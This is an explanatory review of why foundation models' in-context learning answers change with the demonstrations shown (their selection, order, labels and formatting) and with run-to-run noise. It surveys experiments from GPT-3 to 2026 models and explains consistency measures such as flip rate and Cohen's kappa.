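# Why a foundation model's answers change with the demonstrations it is shown, and what that means for trust in deployment

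## In-context learning and how its answers can disagree

In-context learning is a way to give a trained AI model a task by placing a few solved examples in its input, followed by a new case for it to answer. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, do not change. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2023) traces the concept to a 2020 paper by Brown and colleagues.

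In-context learning works on foundation models, which *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes as large neural networks that developers first train on massive and varied data and then adapt to many tasks. Fine-tuning adapts a model through further training that changes its weights, while in-context learning requires only a prompt, the text (or text and images) that a user or program sends.

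In in-context learning, a model's answer depends on the examples as well as the question. A model that puts a customer's message in one category after seeing four examples may put it in another after seeing four different ones, or the same four in a new order. In *Securing Reliability*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2024) listed inconsistency among the problems of in-context learning, along with toxicity, hallucination, disparity between groups and vulnerability to attack. Yang and colleagues consider a model reliable only if it works consistently as well as accurately.

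### From a prompt to an answer

Suppose a shop sorts its messages into "billing" and "technical". A message shown with its category is a demonstration, the demonstrations in one prompt form a demonstration set, and the number of demonstrations in the set is the number of shots. The query is the new message to be sorted, in this case "The payment page freezes when I enter my card number". Two employees have each picked four demonstrations.

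| Employee A's set | Employee B's set |
|---|---|
| "You charged me twice in March." → billing | "You charged me twice in March." → billing |
| "Please send me last year's invoice." → billing | "The checkout page rejects my discount code." → billing |
| "The app closes when I open the camera." → technical | "The app closes when I open the camera." → technical |
| "The invoice download button does nothing." → technical | "There is no sound in video calls." → technical |

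A template turns the set and the query into one string. It might write "Message:" before each text and "Category:" before each label, and break off after the last "Category:". The model then computes a score for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. As Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, write it, a token i with score yᵢ has the probability

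exp(yᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ / T)

where T is the temperature, a setting that the user can often choose. Take invented scores of 2.0 for "technical" and 1.2 for "billing" after A's set, and ignore all other words. At T = 1 the probabilities are 0.69 and 0.31. At T = 0.5 they spread to 0.83 and 0.17, and as T approaches zero the leading word takes everything. If B's set moves the scores to 1.5 and 1.9, "billing" leads with 0.60, and the same model has given two answers to one message.

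Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, put the whole procedure in one line:

f(x; D) = argmax over y of p( v(y) | c(D, x) )

Here x is the query, D the demonstrations, c the assembly of both into a prompt, and v(y) the word that stands for label y. The formula depends on the demonstrations as well as the query, so in-context learning gives a different classifier for each choice of demonstrations, their order and the template. The definition does not require any two of these classifiers to agree.

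### What can change the answer

The two employees chose different examples. Either could also have kept the same four examples but listed the technical ones first. That would change the computation, because in most language models each position uses information only from itself and earlier positions.

Labels can vary too. Some may be wrong, or all four may belong to one category. Studies differ on how much this matters. In the experiments of *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), random labels did about as well as correct ones, while replacing every example's input with the query significantly reduced performance. Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023), in *The ICL Consistency Test*, cite later work in which correct labels did matter, though how much depended on model size and on how wordy the instruction was.

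The formatting of the examples can also change a model's answers. In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) gave models the same examples either with an arrow before the label or as questions and answers. T0++ produced invalid answers, mostly nouns, in the arrow format, and valid answers with near-chance accuracy in the question-and-answer format.

Many prompts open with an instruction, which can also be reworded without changing the task. Weber and colleagues systematically combined such choices, including two or five examples, balanced or random labels, different instructions, and examples from the same task or a different one. They applied the resulting 96 set-ups to the same 600 items.

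Run-to-run noise occurs even when the prompt stays the same. Above temperature zero, the model picks each token by a weighted random draw, so repeated runs can differ. At zero, it should in theory always pick the most likely token (*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, 2025). Atil and colleagues ran five models ten times on eight tasks at temperature zero with a fixed seed, and still saw accuracy vary by up to 15 points between runs. When they ran a small Llama model on their own hardware without the usual speed optimisations, it gave the same results every time. They suspect the optimisations cause the variation, though they could not check this for models that others host.

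Such noise mainly changes answers when the model's top two options are almost equally likely. *Exact on Paper* (2026) tests shortcuts that speed up a model and should leave its output unchanged. The tenth of items with the narrowest margins between the two leading tokens held 70% of the changed answers. Long outputs predicted the changes almost as well, so the margin may not fully explain them. A message at 0.69 against 0.31 is fairly safe from this noise, unlike one at 0.501 against 0.499.

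Researchers studying prompts therefore need to send some identical prompts twice, or they will count noise as an effect of the prompt. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Ok, Park and Lee (2026) did this for a related change, the order of the options in multiple-choice questions. GPT-6 Luna's answers differed on 21% of questions when the order changed and on 17% when the same order was sent twice, so the effect of reordering was much smaller than the 21% alone would suggest. For the two other closed models they tested, reordering changed answers about as often as repeating did.

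### When the examples leave the task open

Some answers disagree because the examples imply different rules, which is not the model's fault. Employee A filed a broken invoice button under "technical", which suggests that malfunctions go there even when money is involved. Employee B filed a checkout fault under "billing", which suggests that anything to do with paying goes there. A careful human clerk would therefore file the frozen payment page under "technical" when following A's examples and "billing" when following B's. If the examples were only the double charge, the invoice request, the camera and the missing sound, both rules would fit, and the clerk would have to guess.

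Tamkin and colleagues call it task ambiguity when more than one task is consistent with the instructions and examples. They distinguish it from an unclear input to a clear task, such as a pronoun that could refer to either of two people. In their test, each sentence has two features, for instance an animal and an outdoor location, and only one of them decides the label. An ideal learner would score at chance until an example separates the two features, and perfectly from then on. All the models they tested did considerably worse than this.

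When demonstrations fit more than one task, the task a model performs depends on its own biases. Si and colleagues showed GPT-3 models positive film reviews labeled 1 and negative restaurant reviews labeled 0, then tested them on cases where sentiment and topic implied different labels, such as praise for a restaurant. The models strongly favored sentiment. Across several datasets, one of the models, text-davinci-002, followed the alternative feature (topic or length, for example) in only 30.5% of test cases. Replacing 0 and 1 with words that named that feature, such as "short" and "long", raised this rate by 24.4 percentage points, slightly more than the 21.1 points from examples that fit only that feature.

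Newer models have the same problem. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, asked a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters to match countries with sports, keeping the template and the pool of queries fixed. The model was right 20% of the time with eight examples that fitted several rules, and 60% of the time with eight that pointed more clearly to one rule. Adding ambiguous examples did not help, since accuracy was 27% with two of them and 20% with eight. They explain why with a toy case. The example "0 and 0 give 0" fits addition, subtraction and multiplication equally, so repeating it does not help the learner choose among them.

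Part of what experiments record as selection sensitivity (the variation in results when the demonstration set changes) may thus be a proper response to a different request. A study that swaps sets without checking that they define the same task will overstate how much of the variation is the model's fault. This explanation does not apply to reordering, because the same examples fit the same rules in any order, unless the order itself means something, as it would if later examples reflected a newer policy. It also does not apply to faithful rewording of an instruction, and certainly not to two runs of the same prompt.

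### Measures of disagreement

Suppose a model sorts 100 messages under each of three prompts, again into two categories. It gets 73 messages right under every prompt and 9 wrong under every prompt. Its answers change on the other 18, with 11 wrong only under the first prompt, 6 only under the second and 1 only under the third. The accuracies are then 80%, 85% and 90%.

| Measure | Definition | In this case |
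|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of accuracy | Typical distance of a prompt's accuracy from the average | 5 points |
| Range | Best accuracy minus worst | 10 points |
| Worst-prompt accuracy | Accuracy under the least successful prompt | 80% |
| Flip rate | Share of queries whose answer changes at least once | 18% |
| Agreement between two prompts | Share of queries with the same answer under both | 83%, 88% and 93% for the three pairs |

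The first three measures compare totals and require knowing the correct answers. The flip rate and agreement compare answers query by query and don't require the correct answers, so an operator can compute them on live messages. But they don't measure whether a stable answer is correct. For example, a model that files every message under "billing" has a flip rate of zero.

These figures depend on how they are calculated. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), the standard deviation is over ten fixed demonstration sets with one sampled output per query and set, so it includes some run-to-run noise. Atil and colleagues report a "worst possible accuracy" that counts a question as right only if the answer was correct in every run. Applying that measure to the three prompts would give 73% instead of 80%.

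Raw agreement can also overstate a model's consistency when one label dominates. If two prompts each produce the answer "billing" 90% of the time, they would agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of messages. Weber and colleagues therefore use Cohen's kappa, which subtracts chance agreement and rescales the rest so that perfect agreement is 1. In this example, an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

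The flip rate has a trap of its own. A query that has changed its answer once counts as flipped however many prompts follow, so a further prompt can raise the rate but never lower it. In the example the second and third prompts alone disagree on 7 messages; adding the first brings the count to 18. Suppose that each prompt independently has a probability p of drawing the less usual of two answers to a query. The chance that m prompts do not all agree is

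1 − (1 − p)ᵐ − pᵐ

With p = 0.1, the flip rate is 18% for two prompts, 27% for three, 41% for five and 65% for ten, even though the model is equally erratic in each case. Two flip rates are therefore comparable only when they are based on the same number of prompts.

### Equal accuracy does not mean equal answers

Suppose two prompts are each 85% accurate on the same 100 queries, so each gets 15 wrong. They could disagree on no queries, if they give the same wrong answers to the same 15, or on as many as 30, if no query is wrong under both. They can't disagree on more than 30 because every disagreement requires at least one wrong answer, and there are only 30 wrong answers in total. With two categories and k shared errors, the number of disagreements is 30 − 2k. If the errors were independent, they would overlap on about 2 queries, leaving about 25 or 26 disagreements, close to the maximum.

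Ok and colleagues derive the general limit for reordered options, and the same counting argument applies to demonstrations. Across K prompts with average accuracy A, the flip rate cannot exceed K(1 − A) or 1, whichever is smaller. For two prompts at 85% accuracy, the limit is 0.30. With seven or more prompts at 85%, the limit is 1, so the answer to every query could change at least once. Two prompts must also disagree on at least as large a share of queries as the difference between their accuracies. A gap in accuracy therefore proves that they disagree, but they can also disagree when their accuracies are equal.

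In practice, prompts that score similarly can produce different answers. Among 15 instructions for one task, Weber and colleagues found two groups that both scored well but produced very different predictions. In *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026), prompts of similar accuracy for a Llama model had very different flip rates across three paraphrases. Ok and colleagues found that flips fall steeply as accuracy rises, but they were comparing 41 models across 12 benchmarks. Their result suggests that a better model will probably flip less, but it is little help in predicting which of two equally accurate prompts will be steadier.

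Different parts of the problem call for different kinds of evidence. Controlled experiments, which change one part of the prompt and keep the rest fixed, can establish that the change alters answers and by how much. They do so only for the models tested, so results from 2020 to 2024 need checking on newer ones. Theory and measurements inside the model address why answers change. Observing working systems can show whether the effect reaches anyone, since the prompt may be fixed or may change with every query. User studies can show whether people notice inconsistent answers and rely on them less, which accuracy figures don't measure. Trials of remedies test whether better examples, corrected probabilities or retraining reduce the disagreement, how much they reduce accuracy, and how much computing they need.

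## Controlled experiments on models of 2020 to 2024

Within a year of the 2020 paper on OpenAI's language model GPT-3, researchers had begun to vary the model's prompts one feature at a time. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) tested GPT-3 with 2.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters, and the older GPT-2 with 1.5 billion. They used six text classification datasets, one dataset of facts for the model to complete, and two that require the model to extract a detail, such as an airline, from a sentence.

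"Calibrate Before Use" (2021) tested the effect of order on SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences to be classified as positive or negative. It drew ten sets of four demonstrations and ran the smallest GPT-3 model it tested on all 24 orders of each set. Reordering alone could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%, close to the best systems of the time. With only two demonstrations, a complaint about a Disney sequel followed by praise for an independent film gave 88.5%, and the same two in reverse gave 51.3%. The labels "Positive" and "Negative" make the task clear, so confusion about the task is unlikely to explain these differences.

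### Three biases in GPT-3

Zhao and colleagues traced the instability to three biases. One, majority label bias, is a tendency to give the answer that appears most often in the demonstrations. When the prompt contained four completed facts, 50.2% of the model's answers repeated one of the four answers shown, although a repeat was correct only 24.7% of the time. This bias can make one demonstration worse than none. On DBPedia, which has 14 topics, the smallest GPT-3 fell from 36.0% with no demonstrations to 25.9% with one. Zhao and colleagues attributed such drops to the model repeating the only label in the prompt.

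Recency bias is a model's tendency to repeat answers near the end of the prompt, and it can outweigh the answer most of the demonstrations give. After three positive reviews followed by one negative, the model answered "Negative" for nearly 90% of a balanced test set. On factual questions, it overused the answers from the first two demonstrations by 8.5 and 8.3 percentage points, and those from the last two by 14.3 and 16.1.

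Common token bias is a model's tendency to predict words that are frequent in its training text. On DBPedia, where every topic is equally common, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". The label words stay the same when the demonstrations change, so this bias cannot by itself make the model's answers differ between two sets of demonstrations. The other two biases can add to its effect or work against it.

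Together, the biases mostly shifted the model's probabilities in the same direction for all queries. Under one prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a high probability for many negative reviews, but positive reviews still scored higher. Raising the cut-off for "Positive" from 0.5 to 0.68 would have made it 94% accurate. Zhao and colleagues based a correction on this observation.

Larger models did not reliably solve the problem. The table gives their mean accuracy over five random sets of four demonstrations, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

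| Dataset | Task | GPT-3, 2.7 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Sentiment, 2 labels | 59.1 ± 10.2 | 93.6 ± 3.3 |
| DBPedia | Topic, 14 labels | 61.0 ± 12.8 | 84.6 ± 5.8 |
| TREC | Type of question, 6 labels | 25.8 ± 11.5 | 60.2 ± 7.6 |
| AGNews | News topic, 4 labels | 43.3 ± 8.3 | 61.0 ± 10.9 |
| CB | Whether one text implies another, 3 labels | 43.5 ± 11.9 | 45.2 ± 19.4 |
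| RTE | Whether one text implies another, 2 labels | 44.0 ± 1.4 | 58.7 ± 11.9 |

The larger model was more accurate on all six datasets, but its accuracy varied less on only three of them. On RTE, the small model's accuracy was steady because the model could not do the task, so the quality of the demonstrations made little difference. The researchers did not balance the labels within each set of demonstrations, so part of this variation probably comes from majority label bias.

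### Twenty-four orders of the same four examples

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues studied demonstration order across more models in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (2021). They tested four sizes of GPT-2, from 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3 with 2.7 and 175 billion. They used eleven classification tasks, mostly with four demonstrations. For each task they ran all 24 orders of five random sets, or 120 prompts per model. For the largest model, cost limited them to two sets and 12 orders of each.

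On SST-2, some orders of the demonstrations gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%. With most of the failing prompts, the model predicted one label far more often than the other. This is enough to explain the low scores, because a model that gives every sentence the same label scores 50% on a balanced test set. Two failing orders would disagree on every query if one always led to "positive" and the other to "negative".

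Good orders did not carry over between models. One order gave 88.7% accuracy on the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 but 51.6% on the 0.8-billion-parameter version. Lu and colleagues also ranked the 24 orders of one SST-2 set by accuracy for each model. The Spearman correlation between the two GPT-3 models' rankings was 0.05, where 1 means identical rankings and values near 0 mean unrelated ones. This correlation is weaker evidence than the 37-point drop, because the largest GPT-3 averaged 93.9% on SST-2 with a standard deviation of only 0.6 points, and when accuracy barely differs between orders, their ranking is mostly chance.

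Label order did not explain the pattern either. Four balanced examples allow six sequences of positive and negative labels, and the sequences that worked for one model did not reliably work for another. If recency bias were the only cause, and every model favoured the last label to the same degree, the same sequences should fail in every model. The recency results by label sequence came only from the smallest GPT-3, so the bias may be real in that model and differ in strength in others.

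Adding demonstrations raised the accuracy of the GPT-2 models, but their accuracy still varied widely with the order of the demonstrations, sometimes more than before. Fine-tuning is much steadier. Lu and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning from different random starting points typically gave a standard deviation below one point. They also proposed a way to choose an order without labelled data.

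### Choosing different examples

Zhang, Feng and Tan (2022), in *Active Example Selection for In-Context Learning*, tested whether every demonstration set has a good order, as it would if order were the whole problem. Using a GPT-2 model with 345 million parameters, they drew 30 random sequences of four demonstrations for each of four tasks, AGNews, SST-2, TREC and a set of Amazon reviews. The best and worst sequences differed by more than 30 points on every task. On three of the four, the worst sequence scored below random guessing. On TREC it scored 10.0%, compared with 16.7% for guessing among the six labels.

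They then tried all 24 orders of each set and kept the one that did best on 100 separate labelled cases. This raised accuracy by 8.1 points on average, but accuracy still varied widely between sets. On AGNews, it ranged from 32.7% to 79.6% even with each set in its best order. On TREC, 9 of the 30 sets in their best order still did worse than random demonstrations. Reordering therefore cannot remove the effect of which examples are chosen, at least in this small model.

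Zhang and colleagues also tested two of the smaller GPT-3 models, Ada and Babbage, on five random sets of demonstrations per task. Babbage was fairly steady on the two-label tasks, with standard deviations of 0.8 points on Amazon reviews and 2.7 on SST-2. But on AGNews, which has four topics, its standard deviation was 14.0 points, and Ada's was 17.5. Zhang and colleagues expected less variation from the largest GPT-3, which they did not test. Zhao and colleagues had found a standard deviation of 10.9 points for that model on AGNews, so the improvement would probably be modest, although the two studies used different demonstrations.

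These experiments do not settle whether the selection of demonstrations or their order matters more. Zhao and colleagues judged that order could matter at least as much as selection, while Zhang and colleagues showed that some sets of demonstrations perform poorly in any order. *Order Matters* (2025) later measured the two effects separately.

### The dispute over labels

In 2022 Min, Lyu and colleagues reported in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* that wrong labels in demonstrations mostly did not mislead the models. They tested six models, from 774 million parameters to the largest GPT-3, using two methods for each. In the direct method, the model scores each label given the text. In the channel method, it scores the text given each label. They tested most of the models on 26 datasets with 16 demonstrations, drawn at random five times, and the two largest on six datasets with three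 draws.

When Min and colleagues replaced the correct labels with random ones, performance fell by 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Replacing the inputs with sentences from an unrelated source lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points with the direct method. Showing inputs without labels, or labels without inputs, did about as badly as showing no demonstrations, or worse. They concluded that demonstrations mainly convey the kind of text, the possible labels and the format. The model then relies on links between inputs and labels that it learned in training, such as the one between a glowing review and the word "positive".

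Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, objected that the averages hid large differences between tasks. They tested GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion) on 17 classification datasets and fitted a line through the results:

y = β₀ + β₁s

Here y is accuracy and s is the percentage of demonstrations with correct labels, so the slope β₁ is the number of points of accuracy lost for each one-point drop in s. The combined slope was 0.309. In a task with two labels, random labelling leaves about half the labels correct, so this slope implies a loss of about 15 points of accuracy compared with fully correct labels. The slope reached 0.815 for one hate-speech dataset, and GPT-J's accuracy differed by as much as 80 points between fully correct and fully incorrect labels.

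They also compared the loss from random labels with the benefit of having demonstrations at all:

effect ratio = (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with random labels) / (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with no demonstrations)

Suppose a model scores 80% with correctly labeled demonstrations and 75% with randomly labeled ones. If it scores 50% with no demonstrations, random labels remove 5 of the 30 points that correctly labeled demonstrations add, a ratio of 0.17. If it scores 70% with no demonstrations, random labels remove 5 of 10 points, a ratio of 0.5.

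Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of method and tasks. Yoo and colleagues found that models are less sensitive to wrong labels when given longer task descriptions or used with the channel method, which Min and colleagues used for many of their results. Sensitivity was also low on tasks where the model barely beat guessing, since it had little accuracy to lose. Min and colleagues note that several of their models, used with the direct method, were not significantly better than guessing on many classification datasets. They also report a gap of nearly 14 points for GPT-J on one set of financial texts.

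Yoo and colleagues' result has a confound. When one label dominates a dataset, randomising the labels also changes how often each appears in the prompt. Majority label bias could then shift the model's answers even if the pairing of inputs with labels had no effect. When the researchers balanced the labels in the prompts for such datasets, sensitivity fell but still averaged 0.189 for GPT-NeoX and 0.308 for GPT-J, so label counts explain only some of the effect.

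A sharper test is to flip every label, so that, for example, positive reviews are labelled "negative" and negative reviews "positive". The demonstrations then contain a clear rule that contradicts the model's training, whereas random labels give a model that learns from labels no rule to follow, so it may fall back on its training. A model that follows the flipped labels perfectly will score 0% against the true ones. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, ran this test on five families of models, using six two-label tasks, 16 demonstrations per label and 100 test cases per task.

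When the labels in the demonstrations were reversed, the small models hardly changed their answers. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with all labels reversed, so it mostly followed the prompt. The original GPT-3 models fell no lower than guessing, even at the largest size. Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with the meaningless words "foo" and "bar", which a model can use correctly only by learning from the demonstrations. This change reduced the accuracy of small models much more than that of large ones.

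The results of the random-label and reversed-label tests are compatible, because a model can rely on its training when the labels are random and still follow the labels when they are consistent. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) supports the second point for newer open models. Over 100 runs, reversed labels usually made LLaMA and Falcon models significantly worse at tasks they could otherwise do. One mislabelled example in a prompt may do little harm, but a systematic labelling mistake can reverse many answers.

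### Changes in formatting

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues kept the examples and their order fixed and changed only the layout. They wrote rules that generate equivalent formats by varying capital letters, spaces, the punctuation between a field's name and its content, and the numbering of options. Their tests covered 53 tasks, three sizes of LLaMA-2, two versions of Falcon-7B, and GPT-3.5. They measured sensitivity as the gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats.

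With ten random formats per task, the median difference was 7.5 points across models and numbers of demonstrations. In every LLaMA-2 setting, the difference was at least 15 points for a fifth of the tasks. The largest difference was 76 points, for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model. The effect persisted with more demonstrations, larger models and instruction tuning (further training on tasks phrased as instructions).

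The search for GPT-3.5 covered 320 formats. Running each one on every test case would have cost too much, so the method tries formats on small batches and tests those that look best on more cases, then repeats the process to find the worst. The median gap between the best and worst formats was 6.4 points, and the largest was 56.

These gaps are much smaller than the 30 points that Zhang and colleagues found for selection, partly because a range tends to grow with the number of prompts. If accuracies follow a normal distribution, the expected range is about 3.1 standard deviations for ten prompts and 4.1 for thirty, so using thirty prompts would raise a typical 7.5-point range to about 10. The large difference that remains may be due to the earlier study's weaker model and four tasks as much as to examples mattering more than layout.

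As with order, a format that suited one model often did not suit another. Sclar and colleagues compared LLaMA-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. When one model beat the other by at least two points in one format, there was a 14.1% chance that the other would win by at least two points in a different format. In 76% of these reversals, both results were statistically significant. A researcher who compares two models with a single prompt can therefore conclude that the wrong one is better, for reasons unrelated to the task.

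### Counting changed answers

Nearly all of these results concern accuracy, which can stay the same while individual answers change. Weber and colleagues compared the answers themselves across the 96 set-ups of their consistency test. They used four LLaMA models, with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and four Alpaca models, which are instruction-tuned versions of the same models. The reported results are for ANLI, where a model must decide whether a text supports a claim, contradicts it or leaves it open. The large models scored from below chance to 67%, depending on the set-up.

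The researchers tested each feature, such as the number of examples, by comparing set-ups that differed only in that feature and calculating Cohen's kappa between their answers. No model was fully consistent for any feature, and the highest kappa was 0.75. If the three answers were equally common, chance agreement would be one third, and a kappa of 0.75 would mean agreement on 1/3 + 0.75 × 2/3, or 83%, of items, so about one answer in six would change even in the most consistent case. Swapping a well-performing instruction for a poorly performing one changed many answers, while balancing the labels changed relatively few.

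Weber and colleagues also checked how varied each model's predictions were. The smaller LLaMA models leaned more towards a single label, so their consistency may be overstated. *Mind the instructions* (2023), a related study, calculated kappa only for items that the model got right in at least one of the two cases. Leaving out the items that the model got wrong in both cases makes the measure depend less on accuracy.

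Some of the changes in the test, such as going from two examples to five, give the model different evidence, which could justify different answers. The test also covers only one kind of task, so its kappa values may not apply to others.

### From base models to instruction-tuned ones

The researchers changed only the prompt, so differences in accuracy larger than run-to-run noise show the prompt's effect. The 39-point gap from reordering is well beyond the 15 points that Atil and colleagues saw between identical runs. The typical 6.4-point gap for GPT-3.5, which its developer hosts, is weaker evidence on its own.

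These results are weaker evidence of how strongly later models react to demonstrations, because most of the models tested were base models, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Results for the instruction-tuned models varied. Alpaca models were generally more consistent than the LLaMA models they came from, and only the Alpaca models became more consistent with size. Formatting still affected GPT-3.5 and the instruction-tuned Falcon. When Wei and colleagues reversed the labels in the demonstrations, the accuracy of Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, while its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, stayed at or above chance. But text-davinci-002, from OpenAI's instruction-tuned InstructGPT family, followed the reversed labels closely.

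Instruction tuning can make a model less sensitive to some changes, but not all. It can also make the model less responsive to demonstrations the user wants it to follow, such as ones showing a company's unusual definition of a familiar category. Orders and formats that worked well for one model did not carry over even to others in the same family, so only repeating the tests on newer models can show which effects persist.

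## Repeated tests on models of 2025 and 2026

Newer models still change their answers when their demonstrations change, though their accuracy usually varies much less than GPT-3's did. *Order Matters* gives the most systematic figures on accuracy, covering 15 models, eleven from 2024 and four from 2025. A later experiment with portraits counts how many answers changed, on models released up to July 2026.

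### Selection and order measured separately

Swapping one demonstration set for another usually changes the order too, because the new examples have no natural places in the old sequence. *Order Matters* therefore sorted every set by label and then alphabetically. It defined an order as a fixed rearrangement of the sorted list, such as "fifth, first, eighth, ...", so that the same order could be applied to any set.

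For each dataset they drew ten sets, put each into ten orders, and ran all 100 prompts on the same 500 test cases. If aᵢⱼ is the accuracy with set i in order j, and SD is the standard deviation, the two measures are

order sensitivity = (1/10) Σᵢ SD(aᵢ,₁, …, aᵢ,₁₀)

selection sensitivity = (1/10) Σⱼ SD(a₁,ⱼ, …, a₁₀,ⱼ)

Suppose there were only two sets of demonstrations and two orders. The model scores 80% and 84% with the first set in the two orders, and 76% and 82% with the second. The standard deviations across orders are 2 and 3 points, so order sensitivity, which is their average, is 2.5 points. The standard deviations across sets are 2 and 1 points, so selection sensitivity is 1.5 points.

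Across all the models and datasets, selection sensitivity averaged 2.25 points and order sensitivity 1.97, so choosing different examples mattered only about 14% more than rearranging the same ones. The table gives both in points, and its last column gives the ratio of selection to order sensitivity.

| Model | Parameters | Order | Selection | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 2.23 | 2.45 | 1.10 |
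| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 1.34 | 1.46 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 1.29 | 1.66 | 1.29 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 1.19 | 1.55 | 1.30 |
| Gemma | 2 billion | 2.17 | 2.79 | 1.29 |
| Gemma | 7 billion | 1.61 | 1.70 | 1.06 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 2.04 | 2.09 | 1.02 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 1.15 | 1.45 | 1.27 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 1.57 | 2.62 | 1.67 |
| Llama 3 | 1 billion | 1.84 | 2.00 | 1.09 |
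| Llama 3 | 3 billion | 1.52 | 1.72 | 1.13 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 2.77 | 3.93 | 1.42 |
| DeepSeek Distill | 1.5 billion | 3.62 | 3.64 | 1.01 |
| DeepSeek Distill | 7 billion | 2.87 | 2.81 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5 nano | not public | 2.34 | 1.98 | 0.85 |

Within most families the larger models were steadier, but the 8-billion Llama was less steady than both smaller Llamas, mostly because of its results on DBPedia. Its accuracy there had a standard deviation of 8.8 points across demonstration orders and 13.2 across demonstration sets, compared with 1.0 and 1.4 on AGNews. Gemma 3's order sensitivity also varied by dataset, from below 1 point on five of the seven to 5.3 on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. A low average sensitivity is therefore weak evidence that a model will be steady on a particular task.

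GPT-5 nano, the only OpenAI model tested, stands out because selection affected it less than order did. *Order Matters* calls it the most sensitive to order, but this is true only relative to its selection sensitivity, since three other models had a larger order sensitivity. Selection sensitivity exceeded order sensitivity by 9% in classification and by 46% on mathematics problems that require a written solution.

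Two datasets allow a rough comparison with 2021. The largest GPT-3 had a standard deviation of 10.9 points on AGNews and 5.8 on DBPedia. The newer models' standard deviations averaged about 3 points or less on both. Better models probably explain only part of the improvement. The GPT-3 prompts had four demonstrations with an uncontrolled mix of labels, whereas the newer classification prompts had twice as many demonstrations as labels, from 8 to 28. If each label appeared twice, as those numbers suggest, two sets put in the same order also had the same sequence of labels. The selection figures would then exclude any effect of an uneven mix of labels. They may also include some run-to-run noise, since the researchers report no repeats of identical prompts.

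A demonstration's label can still strongly affect small models. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, gave five models of 3 to 9 billion parameters a single demonstration and varied its label. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama, they compared how often the model predicted each label with how often that label was correct. After the most harmful kind of example, 61% of its predictions would have had to change to match the true proportions, compared with 28% after the least harmful. The three labels were equally common, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 67% on this measure. The demonstration's label had no significant effect on Mistral 7B on any of three datasets.

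The variation between random sets of 15 demonstrations again depended on the model and the task. The standard deviation implied by the confidence intervals that Dikaios and colleagues report was 5.7 points for the 3-billion-parameter Llama on science questions and 0.2 points for Gemma 2 on questions about encyclopedia text.

### Nineteen models judging portraits

In *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested much larger models that accept images as well as text, including the leading ones of June and July 2026. They showed each model four labelled portraits, two real photographs and two AI-generated ones, and then had it classify 198 others one at a time as "REAL" or "AI". They kept the temperature at zero throughout.

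The baseline pass used the same four examples that human volunteers had seen in an earlier study. The researchers then repeated the test five times with four randomly drawn examples, keeping the instruction and the mix of real and generated images fixed. Any changes in the answers therefore cannot be due to an uneven mix of labels or to ambiguity about the task, which the instruction stated in full.

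The average flip rate over the six passes was 25.7%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the lowest, at 11.4%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra had one of the highest, at 36.7%. Accuracy also varied. GPT-5.4 scored between 64.0% and 82.2% on the five random draws, and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 92.1% but scored 84.5% on one of those draws.

Such swings can determine whether a model appears to beat people. With the baseline examples, GPT-5.5 scored 87.1%, above the 85.2% average of 1,667 adults who had judged the same set of portraits. With random examples it averaged 84.4%, slightly below the adults' average. Kim and colleagues caution that the accuracy figures overstate the effect of the examples. Each draw took four people's portraits out of the test and put others back, so the 198 test images differed slightly between passes. The flip rate avoids this problem because it compares answers to the same image.

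The researchers sent the baseline prompts again to four of the June models to estimate run-to-run noise. The table compares the share of answers that changed between the two baseline runs with the average share that changed between the baseline and a random draw.

| Model | Identical prompt | Different examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 2.0% | 6.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.1% | 11.4% |
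| GPT-5.4 | 11.6% | 14.4% |

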